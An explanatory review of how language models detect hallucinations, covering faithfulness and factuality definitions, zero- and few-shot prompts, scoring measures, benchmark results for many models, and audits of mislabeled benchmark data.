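# Hallucination detection by language models, with and without examples in the prompt

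## What is hallucination detection, and how is it scored?

Language models, the programs that chatbots run on, learn from large amounts of text and then write text of their own. Most of what they write is fluent, but some of it contains hallucinations. A hallucination is content that the source documents supplied by the user do not support or, if there are no source documents, content that is false. Hallucination detection means finding such content after the model has written it.

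A hallucination detector is any system that marks statements as hallucinated or not. Some detectors are small models trained only for this task, but very often the detector is a general-purpose language model given a text and an instruction to check it. The second kind is easy to set up because it needs no further training.

### Checking against a source and checking against the world

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any words in a summary that the input document does not support, even if they are correct. As models grew more capable, many writers came to use it for fluent statements that are factually wrong.

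Because of that history, "hallucination detection" now refers to two tasks: checking faithfulness, which means comparing a statement with a given source, and checking factuality, which means comparing it with the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations the same way. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a claim c counts as faithful if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to the given doc, c is true".

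The same sentence can get different verdicts in the two tasks. For example, the source could be an invented museum leaflet that reads, "The exhibition on Marie Curie opened on 3 March. It shows 40 of her letters, and entry is free."

| Statement | Checked against the leaflet | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|
| The exhibition shows letters by Marie Curie. | Supported | True, if the leaflet is accurate |
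| Visitors must pay to enter the exhibition. | Contradicted, so hallucinated | False, if the leaflet is accurate |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Unsupported, so hallucinated | True |

The Nobel Prize statement is true, but the leaflet neither states nor implies it, so it is unsupported and hard to classify. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) faced such cases in *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses in which people marked the hallucinated words. The responses came from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives documents and answers from them. Niu and colleagues counted true but unmentioned information as hallucinated, reasoning that models often get detailed facts wrong and that their knowledge may be out of date. They also gave these passages an extra label so that anyone with a more lenient standard can exclude them.

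Researchers may also disagree about whether a true answer is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that, when asked for his address, answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

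To address this, Liu and colleagues would require every test to specify which reference counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority in a conflict. Each claim is then labeled true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. *FaithLens* also counts a claim as hallucinated if the document gives no means of verifying it. With the leaflet as the only reference, the Nobel Prize statement would be "unknown" under Liu and colleagues' rule but hallucinated under the *FaithLens* rule, so a detector that let it pass would be wrong only under the *FaithLens* rule.

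Researchers also often classify hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a statement that nobody can verify from the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) groups intrinsic errors with faithfulness and extrinsic errors with factuality. This grouping is inexact, since the Nobel Prize statement is extrinsic but true.

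### Prompts without and with examples

After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. This model can act as a detector once the prompt, the text it receives, describes the task. It can also use its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training rather than from the prompt.

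A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked example:

```
Does the source support the statement? Answer "supported"
or "unsupported". Ignore whether the statement is true in
the world.

Source: The exhibition on Marie Curie opened on 3 March.
It shows 40 of her letters, and entry is free.
Statement: Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
Answer:
```

A one-shot prompt adds one solved case before the statement in question:

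```
Does the source support the statement? Answer "supported"
or "unsupported". Ignore whether the statement is true in
the world.

Source: The ferry to Dover leaves at 9 a.m.
Statement: Dover is in England.
Answer: unsupported

Source: The exhibition on Marie Curie opened on 3 March.
It shows 40 of her letters, and entry is free.
Statement: Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt has several solved cases, usually with both answers among them:

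```
Does the source support the statement? Answer "supported"
or "unsupported". Ignore whether the statement is true in
the world.

Source: The ferry to Dover leaves at 9 a.m.
Statement: Dover is in England.
Answer: unsupported

Source: The ferry to Dover leaves at 9 a.m.
Statement: The ferry leaves in the morning.
Answer: supported

Source: The exhibition on Marie Curie opened on 3 March.
It shows 40 of her letters, and entry is free.
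Statement: Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
Answer:
```

The correct answer is always "unsupported". The examples change only the text the model receives before it answers, not the model itself.

Real prompts are longer but follow the same plan. Allen, Polat and Groth (2024), in *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, used one template containing a description of the task, a role for the model (such as a lexicographer when the text is a dictionary definition), a definition of hallucination and the question. They left the slot for examples empty in the zero-shot prompt. Their main few-shot version used "1 example per label", which puts two examples in the prompt, one hallucinated and one not. The number in a paper's settings is therefore not always the number of examples the model saw.

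Reading the prompt itself also helps in interpreting a score. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models on factual errors in text and on unfaithful steps in the logs of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their prompts for both tasks contain three worked examples each, so the scores are few-shot.

### Precision, recall and the other measures

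Suppose a detector checks 1,000 statements, of which 100 are unsupported. It flags 50 statements, and 30 of those 50 really are unsupported.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Supported | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged statements that are hallucinated, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated statements that the detector flags, here 30 of 100, or 0.30. The false-positive rate is the share of supported statements that the detector flags, here 20 of 900, or about 0.02. These definitions all treat "hallucinated" as the positive class, meaning the class the detector is meant to find.

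F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.40 here. It stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a detector with high precision but poor recall still gets a low F1.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 910 of 1,000, or 91%. This is only slightly better than the 90% that a detector would score by never flagging anything. Two other measures correct for this by giving equal weight to hallucinated and supported statements. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each class. Balanced accuracy averages the detector's success rates on the two classes, which equals (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

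| Measure | Example detector | Flags nothing | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.60 | undefined | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Some papers treat "valid" or "faithful" as the positive class, which reverses the meaning of their rates. Si and colleagues, for instance, code a faithful claim as 1 and a hallucinated one as 0. If "supported" were the positive class in the example above, the same detector would have a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.95. Its false-positive rate would be 0.70, because that rate would now be the share of hallucinations the detector misses. Accuracy, macro F1 and balanced accuracy don't depend on which class is positive, so they are safer to compare when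 a paper doesn't make that clear.

One weakness of F1 is that it depends on the base rate, the share of all checked statements that are hallucinated. Precision, which matters in everyday use, also depends on it. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors on data from six earlier collections. PsiloQA, a small trained detector that flags nearly everything, had the highest F1 for judging whole sentences, 0.906, on a set of summaries of which 91% contain a hallucination. It scored 0.092 on another set of summaries, where only 3% of the words are hallucinated.

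F1 also depends on how it is averaged. Pooling all statements, as in the table, gives a detector that flags nothing an F1 of 0. Huang and Lane instead average F1 over examples, which gives the same detector credit for every response without hallucinations.

Many detectors compute a score before giving a verdict. In their best competition entry, Allen and colleagues asked the model the same question 20 times and used the share of "Hallucination" answers as a probability. The decision threshold is how strong the evidence against a statement must be before the detector flags it. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it generally causes more false alarms. AUROC, a measure that covers all thresholds, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. It requires graded scores, and Huang and Lane preferred F1 partly because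 several of their detectors return only marked passages.

Scores also depend on how abstentions are counted. Qiu and colleagues let models answer "uncertain" and gave that answer half a point in both accuracy and recall, so a model that always abstained would score 50% on each. On English descriptions of entities that do not exist, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time and flagged only 6.8% of the descriptions outright. Its recall was still 53.4%, because half credit for the "uncertain" answers added 46.6 points.

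### Whole responses, sentences and spans

A detector can judge a whole response, a single sentence or a span (the exact words that are wrong). Human annotators usually mark spans, and researchers derive the sentence and response labels from them. In *SHAM-Bench*, a sentence counts as hallucinated if it overlaps any marked span. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of answers that models based on the output of software tools, labels a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span.

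Some systems check claims, which can be smaller than a sentence. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) splits the sentence "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China" into increasingly specific facts: enoki is a mushroom, it grows in China, it grows in northern China. If the source mentions only China, the last fact is unsupported, and the system marks only the word "northern".

Span scoring generally compares characters or words. The formulas in *SOPO* (2026), a method for training span detectors, treat the human's and the detector's markings as two sets of character positions. Precision is the overlap divided by the size of the detector's set, and recall is the overlap divided by the size of the human's set. Suppose a summary of the museum leaflet claims that the exhibition "shows 60 of her letters". An annotator marks "60" (2 characters), and the detector marks "60 of her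 letters" (17 characters). Recall is 1, precision is 2/17, and F1 is 0.21. Scoring by sentence or by response would count the same detection as correct.

Span scores are lower in large part because models and human annotators disagree over where an error begins and ends. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and measured an F1 of 63.4% for whole responses and 28.3% for spans. Huang and Lane found a smaller gap with the newer GPT-5-mini, which had an F1 of 69.1% for sentences and 49.8% for spans. GPT-5-mini at least partly found 74.9% of the 10,066 human-marked spans, so many of the lost points came from disagreement over boundaries. When it marked too much, it included an average of 23 extra words.

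People also disagree about where spans start and end. The two annotators of each response in *RAGTruth* agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans. Rykov and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human ones on 100 long answers and got an F1 of 0.867 for sentences but 0.569 for spans. Their two human annotators agreed only moderately on which characters to mark. A detector's span score well below 1 may therefore be close to what a careful person would get.

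Span scores from different papers are hard to compare because papers differ in how they score spans when the verdict on the whole text is wrong. If a detector labels a hallucinated text clean, Qiu and colleagues count every marked span in it as missed. Ivanov and colleagues score spans only in hallucinated responses where the model identified the type of error correctly, which excludes responses it missed entirely. Under their rule, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a zero-shot prompt has an average F1 of about 65% for both responses and spans, without the usual gap between the two. The gap reappears for ModernBERT-large, a small model they trained on their own data, which scores 93.6% for responses and 64.7% for spans.

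Even the method of matching spans affects the scores. Qiu and colleagues scored their benchmark once by character overlap and once by having a language model decide whether two spans refer to the same error. Span F1 was 44.4% with character overlap and 36.8% with the language model, although the two methods ranked the detectors in nearly the same order.

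## How many hallucinations do models miss without examples?

With only an instruction in the prompt, the share of hallucinated answers that models miss ranges from almost none to nearly three quarters. The models that miss almost none usually also flag a large share of the answers without hallucinations, so recall alone is a poor measure of a zero-shot detector's performance.

### Errors from real conversations

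Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, looked for hallucinations from ordinary use, whereas many test collections contain errors that researchers asked a model to write. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations that people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two exchanges, which gives 800 answers to judge. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the answers, or 31.4%.

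Of those 251 answers, 157 conflict with known facts, 9 are inconsistent with themselves or the conversation, and 85 conflict with the user's request, for example by answering a different question. Counting the last group, a third of the total, as hallucinations broadens the usual meaning of the term, since such answers can still be accurate.

Ren and colleagues asked six models that anyone can download to judge each answer. The prompt defined hallucination and allowed only the replies "Hallucination" and "No Hallucination". It included no examples or source document, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

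| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.95% | 27.89% | 38.46% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.93% | 45.81% | 50.77% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.42% | 49.00% | 51.57% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.88% | 49.80% | 51.76% | 19% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.28% | 64.54% | 63.91% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.87% | 72.11% | 61.67% | 28% |

Only Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B found more than half of the 251 hallucinated answers, and even Gemma missed more than a quarter. Mistral-7B found 70, and its F1 is lower than the 47.8% that a detector would get by flagging all 800 answers as hallucinated.

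Models that missed many hallucinations still raised false alarms. Llama-3.3-70B missed more than half of the hallucinated answers, and 43% of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. Ren and colleagues also had groups of three or five models vote, but the best group reached an F1 of 62.74%, slightly below Qwen-3-32B alone. They suspect this is because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

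The task is also hard for people. Ren and colleagues compared their annotators' labels in pairs and found an average F1 of 73.8%, about ten points higher than the best model's.

In the setting that Ren and colleagues call "in-context detection", the model sees the first exchange of the conversation while it judges the second answer. The first exchange comes without a verdict, so this is not few-shot prompting, despite the name's similarity to "in-context learning", which means learning from examples in a prompt. Seeing the first exchange raised F1 for Qwen-3-32B from 63.91% to 64.27% and lowered it for the other five models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged many more answers, which raised its recall from 49.00% to 61.35% but lowered its precision from 54.42% to 39.49%.

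### Models that flag too much

The opposite failure appears in older results from RAGTruth, the collection of responses based on supplied documents. Niu and colleagues prompted two OpenAI models, without examples, to list every passage in a response that contradicts the source or has no basis in it. An empty list meant that the model judged the response free of hallucinations. For comparison, Niu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Llama-2-13B, on part of their data.

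| Detector | Precision, whole responses | Recall, whole responses | Precision, spans | Recall, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | 37.1% | 92.3% | 7.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo, zero-shot | 46.9% | 97.9% | 18.4% | 60.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained | 76.9% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 50.2% |

GPT-4-turbo missed only about 2% of the hallucinated responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged were clean. The output format probably contributed to these false alarms, because responses in RAGTruth average 131 words and a single wrongly listed phrase is enough to flag a clean response.

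When GPT-4-turbo checked descriptions of restaurants and bars written from structured data for hallucinations, it did about as well as a detector that flags every response. Its recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%, while 68.6% of the responses to this task across the whole collection contain a hallucination. On the other two tasks, question answering and summarization, its recall was also above 90%, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

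A model can flag too much text and still miss a lot of hallucinations. At the span level, 82% of the text that GPT-4-turbo marked was fine according to the annotators, yet it left 39% of the hallucinated text unmarked. High recall on whole responses can therefore be partly luck, because flagging a bad response counts as correct even if the detector marks the wrong words.

Much larger and newer models have the same problem on some material. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on answers from coding assistants. They took real fixes to open-source software and had a model insert small errors, such as a call to a nonexistent function, into about half of them. The detector received the developer's request, the relevant code and the proposed fix, and had to mark the unsupported parts.

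| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, general prompt | 10.8% | 66.5% | 18.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, prompt adapted to code | 13.2% | 58.9% | 21.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt adapted to code | 13.5% | 50.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on the task | 59.6% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but almost nine tenths of what it marked as hallucinated was correct code. According to Kovács and colleagues, the large models often marked new lines as fabricated. A fix has to contain code that isn't in the source yet, so a detector has to check whether the new lines follow from the request, not whether they appear in the source.

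Small models built for checking answers did no better. MiniCheck-7B had 100% recall and 50% precision on whole answers, the same as if it had flagged every answer.

Over-flagging depends heavily on the material. With the same general prompt, gpt-oss-120b had a span F1 of 60% to 67% on research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. Its span F1 was only 33.1% on the output of developer tools and 17.7% on code.

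### A zero that probably isn't blindness

The worst zero-shot result comes from *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors. In one of its tests, each model had to write tags around the unsupported words in the English part of PsiloQA, a dataset of answers with marked hallucinations (a trained detector has the same name).

| Detector | Span F1 | AUROC by character |
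|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, zero-shot | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the task | 74.8% | 75.8% |

Qwen3-4B's F1 of zero must mean that the scoring program received no usable tags. Roughly half of the text in this test is hallucinated, so even randomly placed tags would often have been right. Either the model judged every answer to be free of hallucinations, or it failed to write tags that the program could read, so the score alone doesn't show that it couldn't recognize any hallucinations.

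The second explanation is more likely, because the same untrained model did better than chance when it only had to judge whole answers. On RAGTruth its AUROC was 76.1% for question answering, 64.2% for summaries and 79.0% for descriptions from structured data, where 50% is chance. Only a count of unreadable outputs could settle the question. Anyone who used this setup would have caught no hallucinations, but the zero is weak evidence about what Qwen3-4B can recognize.

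GPT-5.4-mini's F1 of 72.4%, by contrast, overstates its performance, because so much of the text was hallucinated that a detector marking every character would have an F1 of about 68%. Its AUROC of 63.8% is a better summary. GPT-5.4-mini was better than chance at telling hallucinated words from sound ones, but clearly worse than the small trained model.

GPT-5.4-mini was much stronger on whole answers, with an AUROC between 82.0% and 88.8% on the three RAGTruth tasks. Its F1 was 60.0% for question answering, 57.3% for summaries and 86.2% for descriptions from structured data. These F1 scores are slightly higher than a zero-shot detector would get, because Parchiev and colleagues chose the decision thresholds using labeled training data, which someone with only a prompt would not have.

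### The instruction can reverse the errors

Whether a model misses hallucinations or flags too many also depends on what the prompt asks. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions. A person labeled each answer for factual correctness. Several language models then judged the same answers with a short reference answer provided.

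One version of the prompt asked whether the reference supports the answer, and another asked whether the answer is factually correct. If an answer adds a true statement that isn't in the reference, like the Nobel Prize statement in the museum example, the model should say no to the first question and yes to the second.

The table gives the results for the 300 answers that Llama-3-8B wrote. The human annotator found hallucinations in 134 of them.

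| Judge | Criterion in the prompt | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support by the reference | 110 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 20 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support by the reference | 27 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 17 | 18 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 caught all but one of the hallucinated answers (99%) but wrongly flagged 66% of the correct ones. With the second, it caught 90% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 12% of the correct ones. Many of the first prompt's 110 false alarms probably came from a difference in criteria rather than poor judgment, because the prompt told GPT-5.4 to check whether answers were supported, while the human labels recorded whether they were true.

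Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less. It seems to have left many true additions unflagged even when told to check only for support in the source. That helped it here, but it would be a fault in a task such as summarization, where the user may want to know about everything that isn't in the source. Both models were among the leading ones when Valjakka and colleagues tested them, so general ability doesn't easily explain the difference.

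### Results from more recent models

The most encouraging result comes from *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tests hallucination detection in academic peer reviews. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the paper under review contradicts it or does not support it. Most of the data consists of real reviews with inserted errors, but *HalluPeer* also tests detectors on 1,161 unaltered reviews, in which experts had identified 20 hallucinations.

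| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 95.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 70.0% | 34.0% |

Qwen3-32B caught 19 of the 20 hallucinations and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17. But at Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate, a journal or conference would have to check more than 300 sound reviews to find those 19 errors. With Opus, it would have to check three or four. The recall figures are rough, because a single hallucination changes them by five points, but the difference in false-positive rates is far too large to be chance.

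HaluCheck, a benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of recent models. Its scores are few-shot, but they are useful here because the benchmark tested all 14 models on the same material, and several of those models also appear in the zero-shot studies.

For the text part, Qiu and colleagues had models insert errors into Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. For the agent part, they had models alter one step in the record of an agent's work, for example by misreporting what a tool returned. Half of the test items contain no inserted errors, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

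| Model | Text, Chinese | Text, English | Agent records, Chinese | Agent records, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.35% | 84.87% | 64.55% | 72.28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.62% | 81.53% | 50.60% | 72.12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.08% | 71.33% | 50.45% | 72.36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.57% | 72.10% | 50.00% | 65.80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.12% | 61.75% | 50.50% | 70.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.50% | 63.50% | 45.55% | 70.60% |
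| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.88% | 54.80% | 49.85% | 52.80% |

The low scores come more from false alarms than from misses. On the text part, average recall was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. Average accuracy was only about 65%, so the models earned a little under half of the available points on clean texts. They would have scored slightly better on those texts by always answering "uncertain", which earns half a point.

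The option to answer "uncertain" also makes some models look weaker than they are. GPT-5-mini scored 65.28% on English text, well below GPT-5.4, but it answered "uncertain" for 55.55% of the items. When it gave a verdict, it was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.4. A company that can send uncertain cases to a person might reasonably prefer GPT-5-mini.

On the Chinese agent records, 12 of the 14 models scored between 45% and 53%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% and never answered "uncertain". A detector that flagged every record would do the same. Faulty labels may partly explain the poor results.

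The agent scores may also be a poor guide to real use. Qiu and colleagues tested the same models on naturally occurring errors. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the two kinds of error was 0.95 for English text but only 0.17 for English agent records.

### Which models miss, and which over-flag

When a source or reference is available, the zero-shot detectors in these studies mostly flag too much, as GPT-4-turbo does on RAGTruth, Nemotron-3-Ultra on code and the Qwen models on peer reviews. Claude Opus 4.7's result on peer reviews shows that a zero-shot detector can avoid these false alarms.

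Results are split when models have no source to check against. Four of the six models in AuthenHallu missed more than half of the hallucinated answers, while the models in HaluCheck caught most of the false texts but wrongly flagged many true ones. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in both tests, found 49% of the hallucinated answers in AuthenHallu but flagged about 85% of HaluCheck's English descriptions of things that do not exist. These results don't support a single miss rate for Llama-3.1-8B, and the cause of the difference is unclear because the two tests differ in their data, instructions and use of examples.

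Larger models are often better at detecting hallucinations, but not always. In AuthenHallu, Llama-3.3-70B found 115 hallucinated answers with 87 false alarms, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B found 123 with 103 false alarms. The larger model flagged fewer answers but was hardly better at distinguishing hallucinated answers from the rest. Qwen-3-32B had higher recall and fewer false alarms than Qwen-2.5-7B, but it also belongs to a newer generation, so size may not be the reason. In HaluCheck, accuracy on English text rose from 53.75% for Qwen3-8B to 61.75% for Qwen3-235B, a small gain for a model almost 30 times as large.

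Detectors also miss some kinds of error more often than others. On RAGTruth, they found clear contradictions and inventions more easily than subtle ones, such as a summary that replaces a word with one of slightly different meaning. In HaluCheck's agent records, average recall was 83.9% when the agent misread a tool's result and 82.4% when it called a tool wrongly, but 73.3% when its plan relied on information nobody had given it.

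## How many apparent misses are labelling errors?

An apparent miss occurs when a detector accepts a statement that the benchmark labels as hallucinated. If the label is wrong, the detector was right to accept the statement. Some labels are debatable because careful readers disagree about whether the source supports the statement.

The effect can be large when the labels and the detector follow different standards. Valjakka and colleagues warn that researchers often take benchmark labels from automatic judges without checking that the judge measures the right thing. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 243 of Llama-3-8B's answers, and 110 of those were the false alarms described above. If all 243 were labelled as hallucinations, a perfect detector of factual errors would have a recall of only 55%.

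Many of the recall figures in the previous section are based on human labels, which are usually more accurate than that. Several groups have rechecked such labels.

### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, combined statements and source documents from 14 public benchmarks. They had a language model discard statements too vague to verify, such as those with an unexplained "it", and they removed statements copied almost word for word from the document. This left 1,749 statements, half of them labeled as supported.

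Reviewing one statement by hand took about four minutes, so models narrowed the search:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every statement with a zero-shot prompt and explained their verdicts. For about 40% of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations on whether they covered the whole statement, whether they led to the verdict given, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 statements passed all three checks.
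3. Two of the paper's authors reviewed each of the 344 with the model's explanation in front of them. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

If both reviewers found nothing debatable, a statement counted as mislabeled when both found the reasoning correct and as a model error when both found it incorrect. All other statements counted as ambiguous. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the statements, so they rechecked their disagreements to correct their own mistakes.

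| Outcome | Statements | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The models were clearly wrong in only a fifth of the reviewed cases. Their error rate across all disagreements is probably higher, because the second step had already removed about half of the disagreements, presumably including many where the models were plainly wrong.

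Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels and set aside the 159 ambiguous statements. They call the cleaned set CLEARFACTS and the ambiguous statements GRAYFACTS. They sorted GRAYFACTS by main cause of ambiguity, with 2.5% left over.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document mentions a photographer called Richardson; the statement is about Terry Richardson. |
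| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company calls its tweet a joke and adds that it meant no offense; the statement calls this an apology. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of a language's sounds lists the phonetic symbol ɲ; the statement mentions the Spanish ñ. |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds; the statement gives "around 198". |

Some of these are harder than others. Few people would object to "around 198", but whether the betting company apologized is debatable, and more careful annotation wouldn't settle it.

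The cleaning also changed the ranking of zero-shot models and MiniCheck-7B, the small model trained for checking. The table shows macro F1 for six of the nine detectors, with ranks in brackets. The two R1 models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on output from DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

| Detector | Before cleaning | CLEARFACTS | GRAYFACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
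| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

The GRAYFACTS scores are far below what guessing would give. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. The way statements were selected is a simpler explanation, since a statement could enter GRAYFACTS only if a strong model had disagreed with its label. Models that reason similarly will disagree with the same labels. MiniCheck, which is built differently, loses less on GRAYFACTS and so gains less when those statements are removed. Part of its fall from second to fifth may therefore come from how the audit chose its cases rather than from better labels.

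### Errors the audit could not find

Reviewers saw only statements for which at least one model's answer differed from the label, so every correction brought a label closer to a model's answer. They did not see any statements for which the label and all four models' answers were wrong in the same way.

Reviewing only the misses can inflate recall. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 statements labeled as hallucinated, and reviewers decide that 8 of the 20 misses were supported after all. Recall rises to 80 of 92, or 87%. Now suppose the annotators had also labeled 8 hallucinated statements as supported, and the detector made the same mistake. Reviewers wouldn't see these 8 because they weren't recorded as misses, but counting them would bring recall back to 80%.

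Medical researchers call this design discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients for whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that statisticians typically advise against discrepancy analysis because its estimates are biased.

Seo and colleagues left the four selecting models out of the ranking to limit the bias. This helps only partly, because o1 comes from the same company as two of the four and may make the same mistakes. They also acknowledge that unreviewed statements may have wrong labels. Their preliminary experiments suggested that such cases were rare, but they give no numbers. They warn against applying their total of 16% mislabeled or ambiguous statements to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data. In a separate sample of 100 RAGTruth statements,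 only 15 passed the filter.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabeled RAGTruth's test data in *RT4CHART*. They too reviewed only cases where a model disagreed with the label, apart from a random sample of 70 where the two agreed. More than 98% of that sample was correct, which is reassuring, although 70 cases can't rule out an error rate of several percent. *TriQua* (2026), which splits statements into smaller facts before checking them, gives some reason for caution. It manually checked 50 CLEARFACTS statements that its method rejected but both the label and an ordinary prompted model accepted. Remaining labeling problems were among the main causes of the disagreement.

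Human annotators do overlook hallucinations. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people reviewed errors that a model had proposed in an older collection of summaries, and found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that had been labeled as consistent with their source. In RAGTruth, a second round of annotation on 408 responses raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as closer reading. Yu and colleagues found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases in the full test data as the original annotators had.

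In zero-shot detection on RAGTruth with the fuller labels, GPT-4o mini found 63.0% of the hallucinated responses among those 408 using a single direct prompt, with a precision of 86.1%. On the original labels, GPT-4-turbo had almost perfect recall but a precision below 50%. The models and the selection of responses differ, so the labels can't explain the whole difference, but some of GPT-4-turbo's apparent false alarms were probably hallucinations that the first annotators had missed.

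### People decide between models and labels

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, counted label errors in both directions. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries from two older collections, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600), using a zero-shot prompt and little or no reasoning. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the label and the two models did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

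| Apparent errors due to a wrong label | QAGS-C | SummEval, first 100 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, misses | 6 of 22 | 22 of 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, false alarms | 10 of 11 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, misses | 6 of 13 | 21 of 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms | 15 of 16 | 54 of 59 |

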